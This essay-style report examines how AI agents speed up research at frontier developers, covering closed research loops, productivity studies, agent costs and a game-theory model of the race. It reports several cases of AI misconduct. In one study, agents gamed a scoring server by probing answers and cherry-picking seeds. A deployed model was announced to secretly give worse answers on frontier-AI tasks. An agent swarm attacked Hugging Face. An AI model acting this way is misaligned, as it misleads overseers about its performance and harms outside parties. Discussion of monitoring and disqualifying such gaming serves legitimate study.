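The full version assumes much more. The tool must search through plans that involve changing itself, and it must understand itself well enough to judge them. To hide such a plan, it must also have preferences that give it a reason to mislead people, which Armstrong says depends on how its builders programmed it. Research agents at frontier developers are not evidence for any of this, because people chose to build them for speed and convenience.

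One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. He also accepted that he could show his result only in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it generalised. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This concern doesn't depend on any assumptions about the tool, and it fits the way Claude Code's users have loosened their permission settings.

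### Two closed loops at Anthropic

In a closed loop, an agent sees the result of each attempt and chooses the next one without waiting for a person. Anthropic has published two prominent results from such loops.

In the simpler test, which Anthropic repeats with every model it releases, the model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo, a training site, reports a later figure of 69.61 times for Claude Mythos 5.

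The size of these numbers depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. The test didn't include a condition where the same model could only suggest changes, so it can't separate the benefit of running code from the benefit of knowing more about how to write it. It does show that models have become much better at using a loop.

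The second result comes from research on weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels training data, making many mistakes, and researchers use those labels to train a stronger model. They want the stronger model to end up better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

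(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. They then set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same task. Each agent had its own sandbox and a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned a score. In five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents recovered 97% of the gap. The computation and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per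 agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also ask for scores as often as they liked. Such fast feedback makes agents productive, but it also let them cheat by adjusting their methods to the test itself. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Agents also changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer to that item. Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict limit, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed this behaviour. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

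The results on other data were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried a simple form of one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Another method or a more developed version might do better, but the result suggests that agents may exploit peculiarities of the small models and datasets they experiment on.

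Some of the study's preliminary runs come closer to a test of question answering. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for agents to carry out. Agents made much less progress this way than when they devised ideas as they worked, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents committed to these ideas kept using computation on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed course. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also reduced progress. Without one, agents tended to check an idea's main assumption with an experiment that needed little computation before running full training. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

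A follow-up study put people in the position of a restricted assistant. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 experienced safety researchers for training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. The researchers had up to eight hours each but never saw how their ideas performed. Agents working on the same faults could test one method after another and read each other's results. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers addressed, taking 6.4 hours on average.

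Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates it. Still, the unequal conditions help show the value of feedback, since the agents could test their ideas and outperformed experts who could only propose theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150. The monitors flagged cheating in 2.4% of the agents' methods, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

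### When there is no score to climb

All these loops had a clear measure of success. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes 1,197 trials in which agents chose every proposal and repaired every failure themselves. It concludes that such a loop works when the agents can't alter the measure, each trial uses limited resources, and results arrive soon enough to influence later proposals. Relaying proposals and results through a person also wastes the most time when trials are short and use few resources, so the published experiments show agents at their greatest advantage.

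In four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring program and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

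On TasteVal, which supplies the problem and the score, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same results. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in AI research and development. The findings concern different models, but they would be compatible even for the same model, because a researcher at a frontier developer often has to work out both the problem and how to score it.

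## How much faster research has become

Most measurements of AI's effect on research speed compare people who use AI with people who don't. These comparisons can show that AI helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from letting it act. Anthropic's record of its own code comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of assistants that suggest code and agents that run it.

### Eight times as much code

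At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic's staff already had chatbots in the last two years that this measure stayed flat, so question answering had no visible effect on it. That is evidence that agents caused the rise, but the chatbots of 2024 were also much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 or Mythos Preview. The series has no comparison group of engineers who used the newer models only to answer questions, so better suggestions alone might have produced part of the rise.

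Lines of code also exaggerate the gain because employees now use Claude for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic is unlikely to have given anyone four years for the job, so Claude didn't save the company that much time. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of the human effort behind code written with Codex. It notes that without AI, engineers would build less or build something different, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand is an upper bound on the time saved. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

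### How much of the code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of such a rise reaches the finished product. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return proposed changes.

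The economists matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. They used the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-adopters may be using AI privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

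| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not estimated |
| All three, against none | 17.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three tools wrote 17 times as much code but made 1.3 times as many releases. Research at a frontier developer doesn't end in a release on GitHub, so the release figure may not apply there. But Anthropic's eightfold rise is measured in lines of code, which grew more than any other measure in the table and was the furthest from the finished product.

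The study also comes fairly close to comparing agents with question answering. Demirer and colleagues did not analyse chatbots separately, because people use them on many platforms and for much besides coding. But the comparison group for the interactive agents came from 2024, when chatbots were already common, so the 109% rise in commits is a gain over a mix of developers who used chat and those who used no AI, in unknown proportions.

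Some of that gain may have nothing to do with the tools, since people often adopt a new tool when starting a busy project. To check, the economists ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods explain less than half of the agents' effect.

Besides the permission to run code, better models must account for part of the large gap between autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 became available. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise.

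Busy developers also gained less. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62% and autonomous agents by 7%. Engineers at frontier AI companies are probably more like this group than the average GitHub user, although they also have better models and more practice with them.

### Cursor before and after its agent

The code editor Cursor offers a narrower comparison, because it added a built-in chatbot in 2023 and an agent later. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the agent was introduced. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests afterwards, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post about the study, *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025).

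If these organisations were already using Cursor's chat and autocomplete, the 39% is a gain from agents over question answering, which almost no other study measures. Merged pull requests are also a more demanding measure than lines of code, because someone has to accept each one. But counting them doesn't show whether the changes were as large or as useful as before.

According to LeadDev, Sarkar also found that developers used nearly two thirds of their first messages to ask the agent to implement code. In others, they asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. A question-answering assistant could handle many of these explanation and planning requests. More experienced developers made such requests more often, and they also accepted more of the agent's code.

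*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), by Christian Kästner, Bogdan Vasilescu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, found a less favourable result when it compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with projects that did not. Adopters produced code faster, but only for a time. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from software that checks for likely faults, and these problems persisted. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the extra complexity and warnings were a major cause of the later slowdown, which a study of only the first few weeks would have missed. These were early adopters using older models, and Anthropic says many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code.

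### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In all these studies, people chose when to adopt a tool. METR avoided this self-selection in a trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

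The developers didn't notice the slowdown. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and that after finishing the work they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nearly all of them chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more today, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies is what employees believe.

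METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and the new ones about 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

The tools had improved, and more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. But the people and tasks in the trial had changed too. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the tasks where AI helps most. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so their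 recorded times were unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered the data only very weak evidence of how much faster. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) checked whether the average hid larger gains. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These results make a very large hidden gain less likely among the tasks developers submitted, but they don't cover the tasks developers held back.

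Neither trial compared agents with chatbots. METR either let developers choose their own AI tools or had them work without AI. A trial in which one group could only ask AI questions would measure the difference more directly, and developers might object to it less than to giving up AI completely.

### What researchers estimate about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The estimate therefore includes any gains a chatbot would have provided.

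Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact meaning of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it also said it suspected the earlier estimates were too high. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising another staff survey. METR recommended larger samples and more precise questions.

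"Four times as productive" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a strict definition based on how much faster employees would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, for the company to get as much done without AI as it does now. The essay's best guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55 times, with low confidence. An employee could truthfully report that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI and still be far below four on this definition, because without AI they would have chosen different work.

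METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more useful work people produced. If AI builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour, the gain in speed may be huge even though the dashboard adds little to a research project. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. On one version of that question, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

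These answers are uncertain as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

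OpenAI has a more objective measure, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and it rose as researchers used Codex more. But OpenAI's available computing power also grew substantially over that period, which would let researchers run more experiments even with the same tools. OpenAI hasn't separated the two effects. The count also doesn't measure whether the additional experiments were worth running.

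### Review, computing power and direction

If individual researchers have become much faster, their company's overall progress should eventually speed up too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research that it could attribute to AI. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic measures this doubling against the pace before AI began to speed up the work, and had become less confident that it was still below the threshold.

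Anthropic also called its use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current pace. This suggests that progress might have slowed without AI. If so, AI could be contributing a lot even though the pace has stayed steady. The company's indicators lag, so it could have missed a very recent acceleration. Its index of model capability rose above the earlier trend with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic interprets this as a one-time jump, after which progress continued at about the old rate.

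Faster coding need not mean equally fast progress, partly because of human review, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found signs of the same limit in the GitHub data, estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next. A value below one means more code is of limited use unless people also put more effort into checking and assembling it.

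Their model gives a ceiling on the gain. If code becomes unlimited but human effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output grows by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its supply of code rises by 1%. If σ is 0.25 and θ is, for example, 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26, so even infinite code would increase that stage's output by only 26%. The ceiling would rise if agents took over some of the review, as Anthropic's automated reviewer has begun to do.

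Computing power limits research in a similar way, since faster researchers still have to share the same processors. Redwood Research uses a rough formula in which the speed of research equals

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster people work and C is how much the computing power for experiments has grown. If people work four times as fast with the same processors, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The essay attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not directly provide. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast. With the essay's own guess of 1.55 for L, the same calculation gives only about 1.2.

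The exponents are guesses. The essay gives 0.3 and 0.7 as plausible values for labour, which would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast as before for a fourfold L. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would need an uplift roughly ten times larger than it had observed, while Redwood Research's formula gives about 5.3 times. If Redwood is right, a company could reach Anthropic's threshold while people still did much of the research.

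Someone also has to decide what to work on. Anthropic says its employees' work with capable models has produced far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

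To test whether Claude could help direct research, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was known to have chosen badly and taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

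METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 also found that its research judgement was below expert level, although it was especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the models only had to read a record of the work and give advice. An assistant limited to answering questions could do that too if it had the same record, so permission to run code speeds up experiments more than it relieves the bottleneck in research judgement.

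## Commercial and competitive pressure to use agents

It is still uncertain how much agents speed up research, but frontier developers have other reasons to use them. They sell the same agents their staff use. Researchers' time is scarce and expensive. OpenAI has publicly promised an automated researcher by a fixed date, and each company expects its rivals to use agents whether or not it does.

### The tool that staff use is also for sale

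Claude Code began as an internal tool. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled telling staff around the beginning of 2025 that the company's coding models could now noticeably speed up its own research. Staff needed an interface for this, and he thought the one they adopted was first called Claude CLI. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) traces the tool to a side project by an engineer, Boris Cherny, who remembers Amodei asking him whether he was forcing people to use it. In both accounts, staff adopted it quickly and by choice. Amodei concluded that outside programmers would want it too.

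Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026 its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, according to a company announcement quoted by Willison. That was more than double the figure at the start of the year. Anthropic's later filings for its stock market listing don't break down revenue by product, so more recent figures are estimates. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts Claude Code at $16 billion to $19 billion in late 2026, about a fifth of Anthropic's total. It starts from an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Claude Code and Codex together bring in $24 billion a year. In a survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 16% used Codex, and splitting the $24 billion in that proportion gives Claude Code about $17 billion. This split is rough, because one product's customers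 may spend much more than the other's.

Codex became the default inside OpenAI only after its public release. By February 2026, 95% of OpenAI's engineers used it every week, and the company credited it with a 70% rise in pull requests, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth of them were office workers rather than developers. By November, OpenAI was promoting Codex to business customers in competition with Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

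Agents also bring in more money per customer than question answering. FutureSearch reports that business users who adopt Claude Code spend roughly 20 times as much as those who don't. Customers who already spend heavily are more likely to adopt it, so the tool can't explain the whole difference. But a company that charges by the token earns more when a customer delegates a task than when the customer asks a question about it. Amodei told Patel that large companies were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought plain access to the models.

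Staff improve the product by using it. Anthropic calls this "ant fooding", a blend of its nickname for employees and "dogfooding", the software industry's term for using one's own product. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team describes choosing which prototypes colleagues should try and how good a prototype must be before they get it. Several features, including sub-agents, began as ideas within the team. Amodei described two kinds of feedback. Programmers at Anthropic report what annoys them about the software, and the team changes it. They also notice what the model does badly, and because Anthropic trains the model, it can correct those faults in the next version. The team now builds Claude Code largely with Anthropic's own agents. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that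 by July 2026, 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests came through Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside Slack.

Testing its own products is a good reason for a company to let its programmers use agents, but a weaker reason to give agents access to research clusters. Amodei said that internal feedback mattered more in the early days, before millions of outside users were providing feedback. A company could in principle test Claude Code or Codex on its website and billing software while its researchers only asked questions. But it would learn less about long, difficult research tasks, and it would have nobody to try an unreleased model on such tasks.

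Internal research also lowers the cost of serving customers. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs the company's public models, which cut serving costs by 20%. She describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more research. Writing for customers and investors, she cites the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's researchers use per human workday as evidence of what customers could achieve. A company whose own researchers did not use agents could not advertise them this way.

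### What agents cost compared with researchers

At OpenAI's mid-August rates, agent use over 250 working days comes to $150,000 for the median researcher ($600 a day) and $1.75 million at the 90th percentile ($7,000 a day). The safety researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment earned $150 an hour, which would be $300,000 over 250 eight-hour days. Pay at frontier developers varies widely and includes a lot of stock, so $300,000 is only a convenient benchmark, and probably a low one for senior staff.

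If a researcher's work is worth exactly what the company pays for it, $150,000 of agent use has to make that work 1.5 times as valuable to pay for itself. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, so at August's rate the median researcher's agents would roughly break even or do better. A researcher at the 90th percentile of spending would have to produce almost seven times as much value. By October, median spending had reached $2,400 a day, which would have to make the work three times as valuable to pay for itself.

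These thresholds are probably too high. Companies try to hire people whose work is worth more than their pay, and the work of a researcher who improves a model that earns billions may be worth many times more. The spending figures also use the prices outside customers pay. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. At that ratio, $150,000 of agent use would cost the company $37,500, and the researcher's work would need to become only an eighth more valuable to cover that cost. This lower figure applies only if the company has computing power to spare. If customers would have bought the same capacity, the company loses $150,000 in sales.

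In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic compared the value of its internal Claude use, at customer prices, with its monthly spending on staff. The value of Claude use first exceeded staff spending in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison makes agents look expensive relative to people, because it leaves out pay in stock and values Claude at more than it probably costs to run. Still, few companies would let internal use of any tool grow this much unless they expected a large return.

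Anthropic has expanded its workforce while using agents, growing it more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold over roughly the same period, which the company attributes partly to Claude. Much of the revenue growth must come from demand for better models, so it is weak evidence about staff productivity. The hiring suggests that the company wants more research rather than a smaller payroll.

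Stix and colleagues call skilled researchers the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier developer has. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running more copies of a model. Today's agents need far too much direction for that, but the shortage of researchers already favours agents over question answering, even though answers use fewer tokens. A researcher has to spend time on every answer before it has any effect, and the company can buy more computation more easily than more researcher time.

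### Targets with dates

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September report, OpenAI said its measurements showed it had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

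The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, so agents that often need correcting could still meet the company's target.

The second target is more ambitious. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn describes the 2028 researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. An assistant that only answers questions could not meet either target, because both require the AI to carry out the research. A company that has announced such targets would have to abandon them publicly before it could limit its AI to answering questions.

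OpenAI's goal seems to affect what it works on. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but doesn't prioritize this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which can then do the same. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

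The dates do not commit OpenAI to recursive self-improvement at any speed. The company says that perhaps no one should pursue a rapid version, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach a full version safely. But investors and journalists can easily notice a missed date, and a decision to slow down for safety may look like failure to outsiders.

### Why companies fear falling behind

Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that automated research would produce a winner-takes-all contest, in which the company with the best model uses it to build a better one and extends its lead with each round. That company would have a reason to use its strongest system internally and to keep it from competitors, who could otherwise buy access and use it to catch up. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to release less.

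Companies have held models back before. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generation model, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. Neither case shows that rivalry was the motive. Stix and colleagues praise the Voice Engine delay as cautious because OpenAI used the time for safety research.

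Anthropic came closer to the predicted behaviour in June 2026. It announced in the documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would deliberately be less effective when asked to help develop frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. The limit did not apply to its own researchers. Willison objected to a model secretly giving worse answers, and later noted that Anthropic had backed down after widespread outrage from researchers.

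Patel put a problem with the winner-takes-all theory to Amodei. If coding agents help so much, the company with the best one should pull ahead, yet the leading companies keep changing places every few months. Amodei replied that the effect had only recently become large enough to matter. He estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the advantage to keep growing. He also said that competitors use Anthropic's models internally and that Anthropic isn't very good at preventing it, which would let those competitors share the gain.

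Amodei predicted that AI would have three or four large companies, like cloud computing, where high entry costs keep the number small. That would weaken the case for pulling ahead whatever the consequences, but a company could still fear dropping out of the group. He described the commercial pressure on Anthropic as "incredible" and said that removing the remaining obstacles to a closed research loop was among the company's biggest priorities.

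The company has since told investors much the same. In the amended filing, Anthropic says that the computing power it uses internally strengthens its "leadership position". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Companies write these documents to attract investors and warn them of risks, so the wording may exaggerate both the promise and the danger. But abandoning such a plan becomes harder once investors have bought shares because of it.

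Anthropic has also explained in *When AI builds itself* why it would not stop alone. It argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads. For a pause to be useful, well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each be able to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

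### The rivalry as a game

A example with made-up numbers can show when this reasoning holds. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to restrict AI to answering questions in their own research or to deploy agents. If both restrict, each receives a payoff of 3. If both deploy, each receives 2, because neither gains an advantage and both are strained by a faster race. If only one deploys, it receives 4 and its rival receives 0. Deploying also subtracts c from a company's payoff, where c is the company's own expected loss from accidents such as deleted jobs or a security breach.

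| | B restricts | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 − c |
| **A deploys** | A: 4 − c, B: 0 | A: 2 − c, B: 2 − c |

If B restricts, A does better by deploying when 4 − c is more than 3, so when c is below 1. If B deploys, A does better by deploying when 2 − c is more than 0, so when c is below 2. B faces the same choice, which gives three cases:

- **c below 1.** Deploying is better whatever the rival does. Both companies deploy and receive 2 − c, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
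- **c between 1 and 2.** Each company does best by copying the other. The game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither company can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Both restrict in one and both deploy in the other.
- **c above 2.** Restricting is better whatever the rival does.

In the middle case, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Suppose A thinks B will restrict with probability q. Restricting gives A an average of 3q, and deploying gives it

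4q + 2(1 − q) − c = 2q + 2 − c

Restricting is therefore better for A when q, the probability it assigns to B restricting, is greater than 2 − c. This threshold is 80% if c is 1.2 and 20% if c is 1.8. Better verification could move both companies from the bad equilibrium to the good one, as Anthropic hopes.

When c is below 1, verification alone doesn't change a company's choice, because the company gains by deploying even when it knows its rival is restricting. Only a penalty or a binding agreement would change that choice. Anthropic's statement that it would slow down if others verifiably did makes sense in the middle case, or if the company cares about more than its own payoff. Anthropic also gives up little by making this statement as long as nobody can meet the condition.

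Pachocki describes the same conflict without giving numbers. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but he stresses that he doesn't think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could consistently hold both views.

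Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how much an incident disrupts a developer's work. After a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In the week after it restricted Astra in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Researchers moved other models onto the idle processors, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Despite these disruptions, OpenAI kept using agents and began releasing Astra in early September.

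Companies sometimes accept delays. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A company may hold back even while its rivals continue if the risk to itself is large enough.

The game's most important omission is harm to outsiders. Hugging Face suffered the attack, but its losses count towards c only if OpenAI has to pay for them or loses business as a result. If an incident causes losses of 0.5 to the company and 2 to everyone else, the total of 2.5 would make restriction the better choice, but the company bases its decision on 0.5. The game also leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as cheaper models and faster medical research, which would count in favour of deploying.

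The result also depends on the assumption that a company restricting alone gets nothing. If it got 1 instead of 0, restriction would be the better choice for both companies whenever c exceeded 1, and the middle case would disappear. Amodei's estimate of a 15% to 20% speedup suggests that in early 2026 a company could have held back without losing everything, though he expected the gap to widen. In reality, there are also more than two companies, and they can respond to each other month by month and choose any level of permissions. An incident at one company may lead to distrust of all of them or stricter laws for all of them, including any that had restricted their agents.

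### Safety as a reason to use agents

The companies also argue that agents will make AI safer. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best ones to fix security flaws.

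Kahn calls this argument circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is not circular if others will build dangerous systems anyway, because defenders will then need good models whatever OpenAI does. But each company can say this about the others, and one company's defensive work adds to the capabilities that another feels it must match. Pachocki accepts part of the objection. He warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing forward at all costs "absurd".

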